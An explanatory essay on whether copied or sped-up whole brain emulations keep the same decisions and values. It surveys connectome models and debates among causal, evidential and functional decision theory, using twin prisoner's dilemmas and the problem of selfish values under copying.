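# Whether emulated minds could be copied or sped up without changing how they decide or what they value

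## What an em is and what copying would have to preserve

A whole brain emulation, or em, is software that reproduces how a particular person's brain works closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has made one of a human being. Suppose someone had made an em called Ruth, and a technician copied her file to a second computer that runs a thousand times faster than the first. Both copies remember the same childhood and think of themselves as Ruth. If they still decide alike and want the same things, each can predict the other by looking at herself, and the two may have grounds to cooperate that strangers lack. If copying or speeding up an em changes how she chooses, or whom she means by "me", they may lose some of those grounds.

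Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the idea its standard form in *Whole Brain Emulation*. Technicians would scan the structure of a particular brain in detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on suitable hardware. The economist Robin Hanson coined the word "em" for such an emulation, and in *The Age of Em* (2016) he tried to forecast an economy of ems.

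An emulation differs from a good imitation on the inside. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a system by its state *x* at a given moment, a rule *f* that turns the current state and the input *I* into the next state, and a rule *g* that turns the state into an output *O*:

*x*(t+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(t)), *O*(t) = *g*(*x*(t))

A second system simulates the first if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first if it also has the same update rule, *f*, apart from a relabelling of the states. *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. Such a model can pick up the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An em would retrieve the memory or report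 that it had none. No diary records what its author did when she faced her own duplicate, so a model that only imitates recorded behaviour is a poor guide to what she would do.

Ems are easy to copy, pause and speed up because each consists of a stored state and a rule for updating it. Copying an em means writing its program and state to another machine. Pausing it means keeping the state but no longer applying the rule. Speeding it up means applying the rule more often per second, and Oesterheld notes in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations* that this can be done with a faster computer or with more processor time on the old one. Ems could also travel as data over the internet. Hanson describes a fresh copy as having exactly the same memories and mental habits as its source, with experiences that diverge from then on. He expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional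 to its speed, from about a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. He also thinks ems could afford to save an archive copy every five minutes of subjective time, as measured by the em's own mental activity.

None of this requires anyone to understand the mind. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that a database of the brain's parts and the local rules for how they change would be enough, and Hanson assumes that engineers could make only a limited set of useful tweaks to an em because brains would remain poorly understood. So an engineer could copy Ruth's values perfectly without being able to find them in the file. For the same reason, the engineer could not compare two slightly different files and tell whether the difference affects any of Ruth's values.

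Copying an em is very different from making one from a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's criterion for emulating an individual brain requires most of the person's memories and skills, so some could be lost. They set aside the separate questions of whether the em is conscious and whether it is the same person as the original. A computer can copy an em's file bit for bit, so both copies lack whatever the scan lost. One can therefore ask whether two em Ruths decide alike without settling whether either is the Ruth who was scanned. Even exact copies might behave differently, however. Sandberg and Bostrom allow emulations to differ through noise or chaos, provided that each stays within the range of what the original might have done under the same disturbances.

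### How far brain emulation has come

Whole brain emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. There must be a level of detail, somewhere between single atoms and the whole brain, below which finer events make no functional difference to coarser ones. If no such level exists, they concede, emulation is infeasible. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most participants put the level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still considered it unresolved which biological details an emulation needs.

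Zanichelli and colleagues found that complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, existed only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly. For the mouse, the largest densely reconstructed piece was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. For humans, it was about a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, in which people had fully checked 104 neurons out of some 16,000 cells. Nobody had recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. They also rated existing brain models on ten scales, and none scored highly on all of them.

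Size is no longer the main obstacle. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* recounts that in 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, for about five minutes of biological time at 1/120 of natural speed. But they had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells. A team at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany has since run a network with as many neurons and connections as the human cerebral cortex. Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* reports the physicist Thomas Nowotny's comment on such work, that a simulation can be as large as a brain without being a simulation of the brain.

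In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems drew wide attention with a video of a virtual fruit fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how it works. An existing model of the fly brain, with about 140,000 simplified neurons and 50 million synapses, receives signals from the virtual body's senses. Every 15 milliseconds the software reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from brain to body in a real fly, and turns their activity into simple instructions such as "turn" or "go forward". Separate controllers, already trained to walk by imitating real flies, move the legs.

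This fly can hardly learn. Eon Systems lists plasticity and learning among its limitations as "largely missing", along with hormonal changes and internal states such as hunger. Asis (2026) started from the same brain model in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, and points out that the original model keeps the strength of every synapse fixed, so it cannot change with experience. A copy of Eon's fly made after an hour of foraging would carry no lasting memory of that hour.

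Lifelike movement is not good evidence of a faithful brain either. In *The digital sphinx*, Bingni Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's connectome to a model of a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walked very much like a fly. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Eon's Philip Shiu concedes that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly". A new map of the male fly's nervous system came out in September, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* called it the largest brain map to date. Hobbyists soon had virtual flies playing video games, and Mineault (2026) responded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". He explains that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact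 strengths and delays, or the electrical properties of the cells.

Still, the wiring accounts for some of the behaviour. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) took 172,433 neurons from a wiring map of one female fly and joined the network to a virtual body by two fixed rules, without training anything. The simulated fly found 95 per cent of the odour sources in nine arenas. When they shuffled the connections but kept the number for each neuron the same, it found 18 per cent. Critics of Eon's fly had asked for this control. The match to biology remains patchy, as only seven of the fifteen nerve pathways they tested met every criterion set in advance.

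Both of these newer models can also learn, because their builders wrote a learning rule into them. In Asis's version, a burst of dopamine during an odour weakens the synapses that carry that odour's signal to output neurons, some of which favour approach. After 30 pairings of an odour with simulated punishment, the approach neurons' response to it fell from 11.3 to 0.3 spikes per second, while their response to other odours changed little. The model could then learn to avoid a second odour and keep 88 per cent of what it had learned about the first. These memories are stored as changes in synapse strength, so a copy of the model's state would include them. But the rule that produces them came from Asis, not from the scan. If the builders of a human em got its learning rule slightly wrong, the em might match the original person at first but diverge from her over the following years, however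 good the scan was.

The fly experiments give limited evidence about how copies behave. Asis ran one simulated brain five times with different random noise, and the learned change in its response to the punished odour barely varied, averaging 11.05 spikes per second with a standard deviation of 0.20. Minnick and colleagues gave one wiring diagram twenty different sets of inputs and starting conditions in each of the nine arenas, and the fly reached every odour source in 161 of the 180 runs. These results are a weak basis for predicting whether a person would betray her own copy. The Asimov Press essay puts the first human brain emulation decades away, and until then claims about how copied people would choose have to rest mostly on argument.

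### Four things that could stay the same

A copy can be "the same" as the original em in at least four respects. The first is its program and stored state, meaning the update rule and everything the em remembers or is in the middle of thinking. The second is its policy, which is the full list of what it would do in each situation it might face, with probabilities where chance plays a part. The third is its values, meaning the things it wants for their own sake. The fourth is its self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about who, where or when one is, such as "I am the copy" or "it is Tuesday".

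An em's program and stored state determine its policy. Given *f*, *g* and a starting state, every series of inputs leads to a definite output, or to definite odds if the program includes some randomness. Two exact copies therefore have the same policy at the moment of copying. They may still act differently straight away, because a policy is a list of responses to situations and the copies may meet different situations. If one copy of Ruth opens a job offer and the other opens a letter of dismissal, they will write different replies, though each would have written the other's reply if the letters had been swapped. Running copies at different speeds also changes what they observe, because a faster em watching the same clock sees it advance less in each subjective minute.

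Different programs can have the same policy. For example, two programs that round numbers differently in a far decimal place might make all the same choices, so moving an em to new hardware could change its program without changing any of its decisions.

Values and self-locating beliefs are less straightforward, because their effect depends on where the file is running. Suppose that both copies start from a file with these two lines in it:

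> Want: the bonus goes to me.
> Belief: I am running on machine A.

The technician starts one copy on machine A and one on machine B. The files are identical, but the two ems want different outcomes, because each gets what it wants only if it receives the bonus itself. The belief is true on A and false on B. A commenter under Wei Dai's post *Where do selfish values come from?* compares this kind of want to a file offset, a number that tells a computer where in a file to look. On a computer with different files, that number would refer to different data.

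Comparing the files would not reveal any of this, and for a while the copies' behaviour might not either. Until the em on B learns where it is, it will keep acting as though it were on A. Once it sees a "machine B" label, its stored state changes, and from then on the two files also differ.

The want in the example is an agent-relative value, one that refers to whoever holds it. Two copies with the same agent-relative values can want different outcomes. An agent-neutral value, such as that nobody should die of malaria, describes the same desired outcome whoever holds it, so copies that share it want the same thing in every respect it covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* warns that philosophers have drawn this distinction in several mutually incompatible ways. For copies, the distinction that matters is whether the description of what an em wants refers to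 that em.

Even then, copies with agent-relative values need not conflict. If Ruth wants her daughter to do well, both copies want the same thing for the same person and can work together. But if she wants to be the one who has dinner with her daughter on Sunday, the copies are in conflict. Most people presumably have values of all these kinds, and an em made from such a person would have them too.

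### Two decision rules and one game

An em's decision procedure is the process that turns its memories, inputs and values into an act. A human em would inherit its original's mixture of habit and reasoning, which is unlikely to be systematic. Two rules from philosophy are still useful reference points because they disagree about the kind of choice that copies would face.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects one expects to be best. The agent holds fixed everything her act cannot influence, asks what each act would bring about, and weighs the results by how likely they are and how much she wants them. Suppose a gene gives people a taste for late nights and also damages their hearts, while late nights themselves do the heart no harm. An agent who follows CDT and feels like staying up will stay up, because going to bed early won't change whether she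 has the gene.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news, counting what the act indicates about things it does not cause, including what other agents do. It scores an act *a* by adding up P(*o* | *a*) × u(*o*) over all possible outcomes *o*, where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome given that one performs the act, and u(*o*) is how much one values the outcome. (CDT instead uses the probability that the outcome would come about if one performed the act.) Since staying up is evidence of having the gene, EDT seems to recommend going to bed early. Its defenders reply that an agent who notices her own taste for late nights already has that evidence, and that staying up adds nothing to it. The two rules usually agree in ordinary life, because people's acts rarely tell them much about things they can't affect, but a copy's act may tell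 it a great deal about what other copies do.

The prisoner's dilemma makes the disagreement concrete. Two copies sit in separate rooms, unable to communicate, and each chooses to cooperate or to defect.

| | Second copy cooperates | Second copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| First copy cooperates | 3 each | first gets 0, second gets 4 |
| First copy defects | first gets 4, second gets 0 | 1 each |

Whatever the other copy does, a copy gets one more by defecting (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). But if both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would each get if both cooperated. Causal decision theory recommends defecting because neither copy's choice affects the other's. Evidential decision theory's recommendation depends on how likely the other copy is to make the same choice, and that likelihood is highest when the copies are identical. For humans, playing against one's own replica is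 a thought experiment, but Oesterheld points out that someone could actually set up this game with ems.

The dilemma depends on each copy wanting the payoffs, such as hours off work, for itself. An em that cared only about the copies' combined payoff would cooperate under either rule, since cooperating raises that total by two whatever the other copy does.

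## Two identical copies face a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose a technician copies Ruth's file bit for bit and starts the two copies in identical virtual rooms, with clocks showing the same time. Each room has two buttons, marked "cooperate" and "defect". The emulation is deterministic, so a given state and input always lead to the same next state, and both copies take any random numbers from the same list. The copies know all this. They must each press a button at the same moment and cannot exchange messages, and each wants the hours off work for herself.

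Under the payoffs in the table above, a copy who presses "defect" gives herself one hour, and a copy who presses "cooperate" gives the other copy three.

Ruth's program, policy and values are the same in both rooms, so both copies will press the same button, and one will never get 4 while the other gets 0. The button they press depends on how Ruth reasons, so this is the simplest case for seeing the effect of a decision rule by itself.

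If Ruth follows causal decision theory, she starts with some probability *p* that the other copy cooperates. Her own choice has no effect on the other copy, so she uses the same *p* for both of her options:

cooperate: 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*

defect: 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1

Defecting comes out one hour ahead whatever *p* is. Both copies do this calculation, both defect, and each gets 1.

If Ruth follows evidential decision theory, she treats her own choice as evidence of what the other copy chooses. She is certain that the two choices will match, so she expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Both copies therefore cooperate, and each gets 3.

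The causal Ruth can work out that her copy will defect, set *p* to zero and correctly expect one hour. She thinks cooperating would have brought her nothing, while the evidential Ruth thinks it would have brought her three hours. They agree about how a pair of defectors and a pair of cooperators fare, and disagree only about what would have happened if Ruth had chosen differently. Oesterheld concludes in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that no experiment could settle this. If an em cooperates with its exact copy and does well, a causal decision theorist can always answer that the copy would have cooperated anyway, and that defecting would have brought the em even more.

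### From Newcomb's problem to software twins

The argument over copies grew out of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the agent to take both. CDT recommends taking both boxes, since the million is already either there or not. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, since people who do so nearly always find the million.

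Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the two puzzles are the same. In his version of the dilemma, each prisoner may take a thousand dollars, and each gets a million if and only if the other prisoner leaves her thousand. The other prisoner's choice plays the role of the prediction in Newcomb's problem. Lewis thought the best way to predict what somebody will do is to put a replica of that person in the same predicament and watch. Among the replicas that would serve, he listed an atom-for-atom duplicate and "a pattern of bits in a computer". Even a poor replica would do, because with these payoffs CDT and EDT recommend different choices as soon as the replica is right slightly more than half the time. Lewis favoured taking the thousand, no matter how alike the prisoners are or how certain they are that they will choose alike.

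Douglas Hofstadter reached the opposite conclusion in a 1983 column for *Scientific American*. In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) describes asking twenty friends by letter to each choose a single move to play against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators would get $3 each, two defectors would get $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator would get $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Everyone would earn $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. Hofstadter argued that if reasoning alone determines what to do, it gives everyone the same answer, just as two schoolchildren who have never met will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. A player then only needs to compare $57 with $19. He called players superrational if they reason like this and count on one another to do so. He thought the argument held even if the other players' answers were already on one's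 desk in sealed envelopes.

Fourteen of the twenty friends defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. One defector, Scott Buresh, assumed that everybody thought the way he did. He felt like cooperating about a third of the time, so he inferred that about a third of the players would cooperate and calculated that he would do better by defecting. Hofstadter complained that Buresh had used his own mind as a model of the others but left out his last step, the decision to defect. Buresh's mind was only a rough model of his friends' minds, but an em facing its exact copy would be right to assume that the copy follows every step of its reasoning, including the last.

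Hofstadter's argument requires every player to be rational and to know that the others are, which he could only ask the friends he wrote to to believe. Exact copies don't need this assumption, because they match whether they are rational or not. If Ruth presses a button on a whim, her copy has the same whim, and if she makes an arithmetic mistake, so does her copy. Oesterheld points out that with deterministic copies in identical situations, there is no possible world in which one cooperates and the other defects. Each is in effect choosing between a world in which everyone running her program cooperates and one in which they all defect.

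The philosopher John Leslie (1991) called this kind of influence "quasi-causing". He imagined having an exact double in another half of the universe. If he wanted a bird killed there, he would only need to throw a stone in the right way here, because a true double could not fail to throw one too. He granted that quasi-causing is not real causation but thought it just as good for guaranteeing that things get done.

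### Functional decision theory

Some people think good news is an odd reason to cooperate. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) offers a different one. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. Two well-made calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Ruth and her copy likewise compute the same function on the same input, so when Ruth imagines the function returning "defect", she has to imagine it returning "defect" in both rooms.

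FDT and EDT agree about copies but can differ over cases like the gene for late nights. An agent who follows FDT stays up if she feels like it, because the gene neither computes nor predicts her decision, so she sees no reason to think it would be absent if she went to bed. EDT gives the same advice only if its defenders are right that, once she knows she likes late nights, her choice gives her no further evidence about the gene. Yudkowsky and Soares regard FDT's main advantage as its ability to distinguish systems that mirror an agent's reasoning from those that merely correlate with her behaviour.

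FDT has a gap when it is applied to copies. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) tries to express the theory using causal graphs, which are diagrams of what influences what. The graph includes a node for the agent's decision rule, and an FDT agent works out what would follow from setting that rule one way or another. This works for Newcomb's problem with ordinary causation, because the predictor's forecast depends on the agent's rule. In the twin dilemma, neither twin's rule physically causes the other's. To cooperate, the agent has to treat her twin's policy as a logical consequence of her own, and the paper concludes that this would require something like a formal theory of logical causation.

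The gap matters little for exact copies, because any sensible theory of logical consequence will imply that the same program gives the same output on the same input. It matters more when two programs are only similar, because we then need a principled way to tell whether they compute the same function.

### The case for defecting anyway

Lewis's reason for defecting is that the other prisoner will take her thousand or leave it regardless of what he does, so he is better off taking his own. If someone objects that cooperators end up richer, a causalist can reply that they had better options. In Ruth's game, a copy whose twin cooperates chooses between 3 and 4 hours, and a copy whose twin defects chooses between 0 and 1. Cooperators do well because they face the better choice, even though they give up an hour by cooperating.

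Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a related defence of CDT, which they credit to the philosopher James Joyce. It holds that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people, so collecting the reward doesn't show that someone chose well. They answer that the predictor pays for the act it predicts, however the agent arrives at it, so any agent can earn the money by predictably leaving the thousand. The defence is even weaker in the twin game, because there is no predictor and each copy's payoff depends only on which buttons the two of them press.

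A better argument for defecting is that a well-informed friend would advise it. Suppose someone who wishes Ruth well can see which button the other copy is about to press. Whatever this friend sees, she will want Ruth to defect, and Ruth knows that without asking. It seems perverse to reject advice that one knows a better-informed friend would give. But the other copy could have such a friend too, and if both copies took their friends' advice, they would end up with one hour each instead of three. A causalist can accept this, because on her view the prisoner's dilemma shows that individually sensible choices can add up to a bad result.

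The impossibility of "I defect while my copy cooperates" does not refute CDT either. In a deterministic world, the past rules out every act that an agent does not perform. Anyone who weighs two options must therefore imagine at least one impossible thing and decide which facts to keep fixed while imagining it. CDT keeps the other copy's choice fixed, while EDT and FDT keep the match between the copies fixed. The dispute is over which of these an agent should keep fixed. For exact copies, the match is as certain as any fact the agent has, which makes this the hardest case for CDT, though it does not force a causalist to abandon the theory.

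Oesterheld cites a survey by Bourget and Chalmers (2014) in which about 30 per cent of professional philosophers favoured taking both of Newcomb's boxes and about 20 per cent favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour both. An em made from a specialist who favours both might defect against her own copy every time, and an exact copy would then do the same.

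Even so, a causalist has reason to cooperate if she hears about the game early enough. Oesterheld imagines an agent who learns in the morning that a powerful being will copy her overnight and make the copies play against one another the next day. She also receives a book on how to commit to any action by self-hypnosis. The copies won't be able to affect one another once they exist, but she can affect them all beforehand, because each will start from whatever state she is in that night. If she can make herself into someone who cooperates, CDT recommends doing so, even if she cares nothing for her copies. An em who took this advice would change her decision procedure before being copied, and her copies would inherit the change exactly. The method fails if she learns of the game only after the technician has saved her file.

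### Whether the game is possible at all

The game theorist Ken Binmore (2007), in *Game Theory*, calls the argument for cooperating with a twin a fallacy. In a prisoner's dilemma, he says, the two players choose independently, so if their choices are correlated, even imperfectly, they are playing some other game. He allows that the argument would be correct for genetically identical twins if the question were which inherited behaviour best promotes fitness, but that game would have only one player. Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, thinks that cooperating in the dilemma rests on the same mistake his mother made when she scolded him by asking what would happen if everybody behaved like that.

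Binmore also argues that Newcomb's problem contradicts itself. It requires that Alice moves after Bob, that Bob knows what she will choose, and that she has more than one choice. He holds that no game can meet all three conditions, because if Bob knows what Alice will choose, she has only one option.

Ems would make such games real, as Oesterheld notes, so the claim that nobody could build one fails. Binmore could still say that the game is not a prisoner's dilemma, and he would have a point about the name. "Independently" can mean that neither player affects the other, which is true of the two Ruths, or that one player's choice is no evidence of the other's, which is false of them. Game theorists can usually ignore the difference because strangers' choices tend to be independent in both ways. Whatever the game is called, each Ruth still has to press a button, and if there is really only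 one player, that player does better by cooperating.

The charge of contradiction would apply equally to any deterministic agent, with or without a twin. Ruth has two buttons, thinks about which to press, and nothing stops her from pressing the one she settles on. Her program fixes the result in advance, but if that meant she had no choice, then no deterministic agent would have a choice in any game, and game theory would have nothing to recommend to such agents.

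### Matching a copy and caring about a copy

People may cooperate with a copy because they expect it to do what they do, or because they count its gain as their own. The first reason is about evidence or logic and works for a completely selfish em. The second is about values and works even under causal decision theory (CDT). Ruth, for example, might care about her copy as she would about a sister, or she might regard the copy as herself.

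These reasons are easy to confuse because they lead to the same choice in the original game. Suppose that pressing "defect" gives the presser *c* hours and pressing "cooperate" gives the other copy *b* hours. A selfish em that counts on its copy making the same choice compares *b* with *c*, because it gets *b* hours if both cooperate and *c* if both defect. An em that wants the largest total makes the same comparison, because cooperating adds *b* hours to the total and defecting adds *c*. Telling the reasons apart requires changing the payoffs so that the two ems no longer make the same comparison.

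One way is to disconnect the second copy's buttons and tell both copies. The first copy can still take one hour or send three, but she no longer benefits if their choices match, because the second copy can't send her any hours. She will take the one hour if she is selfish and send the three if she values her copy's gain as her own.

The opposite result appears if both sets of buttons work but a lone defector gets 10 hours instead of 4. Nothing changes for a selfish em who relies on the match, because she still can't be a lone defector. But an em who follows CDT and wants the largest total now has a reason to defect if she expects her copy to cooperate, because one defector and one cooperator get 10 hours between them, while two cooperators get 6.

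| | A selfish em that follows EDT | An em that follows CDT and wants the largest total |
|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | Cooperates: 3 instead of 1 | Cooperates: adds 2 to the total |
| Second copy's buttons do nothing | First copy defects: keeps 1 | First copy cooperates: sends 3, gives up 1 |
| Lone defector gets 10 | Cooperates: 3 instead of 1 | Defects if she expects her copy to cooperate: total of 10 instead of 6 |

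An employer who saw two copies cooperate in the original game would therefore not know why they did. Their reason would matter once one copy could help another without getting anything back.

### What breaks the symmetry

Exact copies choose alike only if nothing relevant differs between their situations. Suppose one copy's screen shows "You are copy A" and the other's shows "You are copy B". The copies still share a policy, but that policy may now include a different response to each label. If the response is the same for both labels, the copies each get 3 by cooperating or 1 by defecting. If the policy is to defect on seeing "A" and cooperate on seeing "B", copy A gets 4 and copy B gets nothing.

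If Ruth had chosen a policy before learning her label, she would not have picked the one that favours A. She would have had an even chance of being A or B, so that policy would have been worth 2 hours on average, while cooperating regardless of the label would have been worth 3. Once she sees an "A" on the screen, she might wish for the policy that favours A. But her copy sees a "B" and has the same motive to favour B, and if both act on that motive, both defect. The labels let the copies choose differently without giving either a way to exploit the other.

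Many other differences between the rooms would not weaken the match between the copies' choices, because they would not affect the reasoning behind those choices. In Oesterheld's example, one player reads the instructions in Times New Roman and another in Arial. When copies are imperfect, the payoffs determine how strong the match must be to justify cooperating.

Learning what the others have chosen is much more damaging. Oesterheld describes a postal worker who can predict almost perfectly how people will reply to a game like Hofstadter's. As each player hands in her card, he tells her that nearly all the others will defect. She can then learn little more about their choices from her own, so she has every reason to defect as well. He tells everyone the same thing, so nearly all of them defect and his predictions come true. The players would have done better not to hear them. Oesterheld suggests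 that they could protect themselves by deciding beforehand to cooperate whatever the postal worker says.

Real people seem to respond to such news. Oesterheld quotes a summary of experiments, going back to work by Shafir and Tversky in 1992, in which some players learned the other player's move before making their own. They defected 97 per cent of the time when they knew the other had defected, 84 per cent when they knew the other had cooperated, and only 63 per cent when they did not know. CDT cannot explain the lower rate for players who want only the money, because defecting pays more either way. One would expect it if some people treat their own choice as a sign of what the other will do. The usual explanation is irrationality, and Oesterheld doubts that people have strong intuitions of this kind in everyday life. Still, a human em would start out with whatever produces this pattern,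 so it might cooperate with a copy whose move it did not know and defect against one whose move it had already learned.

Copies can also choose differently if each has its own source of randomness, but this would not help them in Ruth's game. If both use separate dice and cooperate with probability *p*, each gets 1 + 2*p* hours on average, which is highest when both are sure to cooperate. Hofstadter found the same for his payoffs.

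But being identical is a handicap when copies need to act differently. Hofstadter invented a game in which twenty people may each send a telegram to claim a billion dollars, and nobody gets anything if more than one person sends it. If all twenty reason alike and don't randomize, they all send or all stay silent, and nobody wins. His solution is for each to roll a twenty-sided die and send the telegram only if one particular face comes up. The chance that exactly one telegram arrives is then about 38 per cent. Twenty deterministic ems drawing on the same list of random numbers would all roll the same face and could never win, so they would need separate random numbers. Labels would work even better, because the copies could all adopt the policy that only number 1 sends the telegram, and one of them would be certain to win. A selfish em labelled 7 might dislike that policy, though she would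 have welcomed it before the labels were handed out, when everyone had the same chance of being number 1.

### One em and nineteen copies

Oesterheld suggests that someone could make nineteen copies of an em and have all twenty play what he calls a donation game. His longer paper gives suitable payoffs: each player either takes $5 for herself or gives $2 to each of the other nineteen. Cooperating therefore costs a player $5 and gives the others $38 in total.

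If *k* of the others cooperate, a player gets 2*k* dollars by cooperating and 2*k* + 5 by defecting. CDT recommends defecting, and twenty copies that follow it get $5 each. Exact copies that follow EDT or FDT compare all cooperating with all defecting, the only two possible results. If all cooperate, each gets $2 from each of the nineteen others, or $38, so they cooperate. A player would do best by defecting alone and getting $43, but an exact copy can't do that.

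The best choice depends on the number of copies as well as the payoffs. With *N* exact copies, cooperating is worth 2(*N* − 1) dollars to each and defecting is worth 5. Three copies should keep their money, since giving would get them only $4 each, but four should give, since they would get $6 each. With twenty copies, giving would still pay if each gift were worth only 27 cents to each recipient. In a very large group of copies, almost any small sacrifice that helps all the others would be worth making, even for an em who cared only about her own money.

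### Whether ems would learn to reason differently

Humans almost never meet anyone who thinks just as they do. Twins are rare, and Oesterheld notes that their experiences often differ a good deal by their mid-twenties. Most ems in Hanson's forecast would have many copies, some made very recently. Because copies can trust each other more, Oesterheld expects them to deal with one another often. He predicts that ems would take non-causal decision theories more seriously than humans do and quickly learn to use them to their advantage.

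If he is right, copying affects how minds decide in a way that comparing the files at the moment of copying would not reveal. Both Ruths would start out choosing the same way, but after a few years among copies of themselves, both might choose differently from the Ruth whom the technician saved, even though every copy had been perfect.

It is not obvious how they would learn this lesson, however, because no result of a game can refute causal decision theory. A causal Ruth might still get into the habit of cooperating because it has gone well, or commit herself to cooperating before each new round of copying. Either way, she would come to act as an evidential Ruth does without accepting evidential decision theory.

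Selection could have the same effect on a society of ems without changing any individual. Oesterheld imagines a planet where near-copies of agents appear in proportion to how much the originals earn in games like these. Agents that cooperate with their copies and defect against everyone else would spread at the expense of agents that always defect. Suppose two clans of equal size play Ruth's game only among themselves, and one always cooperates while the other always defects. If each clan grows in proportion to its payoff, the ratio of cooperators to defectors triples every round, and after five rounds there are 243 times as many cooperators. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) likewise finds that FDT twins outperform CDT twins, and that an FDT agent stops cooperating when it faces a CDT agent.

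This kind of selection rewards cooperation among copies, whatever motivates it. A clan of ems who love one another, or who have a fixed habit of helping anyone who shares their name, would grow just as fast as a clan of evidential decision theorists. Oesterheld lists such hard-wired rules among his reasons for thinking that superrational reasoning matters little on Earth. He expects the same reasons to limit its importance for ems, perhaps so much that it hardly matters in practice.

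Another of his reasons is that ordinary incentives already produce most of the cooperation that superrationality would. People usually meet more than once, so someone who cheats today can expect retaliation later. Even causal reasoners can cooperate by using strategies such as tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. Copies who share an office could do the same. He also points out that humans live in conditions where superrationality could have evolved, at least weakly, yet most people don't reason that way.

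His remaining reason is that a weak correlation with each of a vast number of agents can outweigh the direct effects of an act, but Earth has too few people for that. This applies less well to ems than his other reasons do, because an em might have thousands of copies, each far more like it than any two humans are like each other. The case for ordinary cooperation applies best. Ems would have the most use for non-causal reasoning in dealings that happen once, leave no record and come too soon after copying for anyone to have made a promise.

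## A selfish em is copied

In Ruth's game, each copy wanted the hours off work for herself. Ruth also wanted things for herself before she was copied, but "herself" did not yet mean one copy rather than the other. Suppose now that Ruth cares mostly about her own pleasure, and the technician again copies her file perfectly.

Wei Dai describes the resulting problem in the comments under *Where do selfish values come from?*. In the example, applied here to Ruth, she learns that after the copying, one of the copies can either take 1 unit of pleasure for itself or give 2 units to the other copy.

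Before the copying, Ruth has no reason to favour either copy, since both will remember being her. If she counts the pleasure of both as her own, she values giving at 2 and taking at 1. If she thinks she has an even chance of becoming either copy, she values giving at 1 on average and taking at ½. Either way, she hopes that the copy with the choice will give. But after the copying, that copy takes, because it gets 1 unit by taking and nothing by giving.

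The change is easier to see if we describe the outcomes without the word "me". Suppose the copy with the choice runs on machine A and the other on machine B. Before the copying, Ruth would rather the em on B got 2 units than the em on A got 1. Afterwards, the em on A has the opposite preference. The only new fact it has learned is "I am the em on A", and because its values are agent-relative, that fact reverses its ranking of the two outcomes. Its file still contains the same want, "pleasure for me", and the same rule for acting on it. Ruth already knew where each choice would lead and that the em on A would be the one choosing.

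Ordinary travel changes what people want in a similar way, but without conflict. Someone who wants good weather wherever she is, and who flies from Lisbon to Leeds on Monday night, wants sun in Lisbon on Monday and in Leeds on Tuesday. On Monday she already hopes for sun in Leeds on Tuesday, because she knows she will be there, so her earlier and later wishes agree. Ruth's wishes cannot agree in this way because she has two futures, and each copy will care about only one.

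Evidential reasoning does not help here because only one copy has a choice, as in the case where the second copy's buttons did nothing. Repeating the offer would give selfish copies an ordinary reason to return favours. If the technician made the offer a hundred times, each time to a copy picked by a coin toss, two copies that always took would end up with about 50 units each, while two that always gave would end up with about 100 each.

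In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) see the same difficulty with preserving a set of goals by entrusting them to emulations of people who hold them. They note that human goals are partly agent-relative, so copies of one brain could end up in conflict as each pursued its own happiness. They argue that digital error correction could store a mind for millions of years with hardly any risk of error, but this would preserve its selfish desires too. They suggest that engineers might modify emulations to be more devoted to the shared goal, or that strong institutions might make up for the emulations' failings.

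### Three designs for a selfish agent

Dai's post asks how one would program an agent to be selfish, and offers three designs. Copying affects each of them differently.

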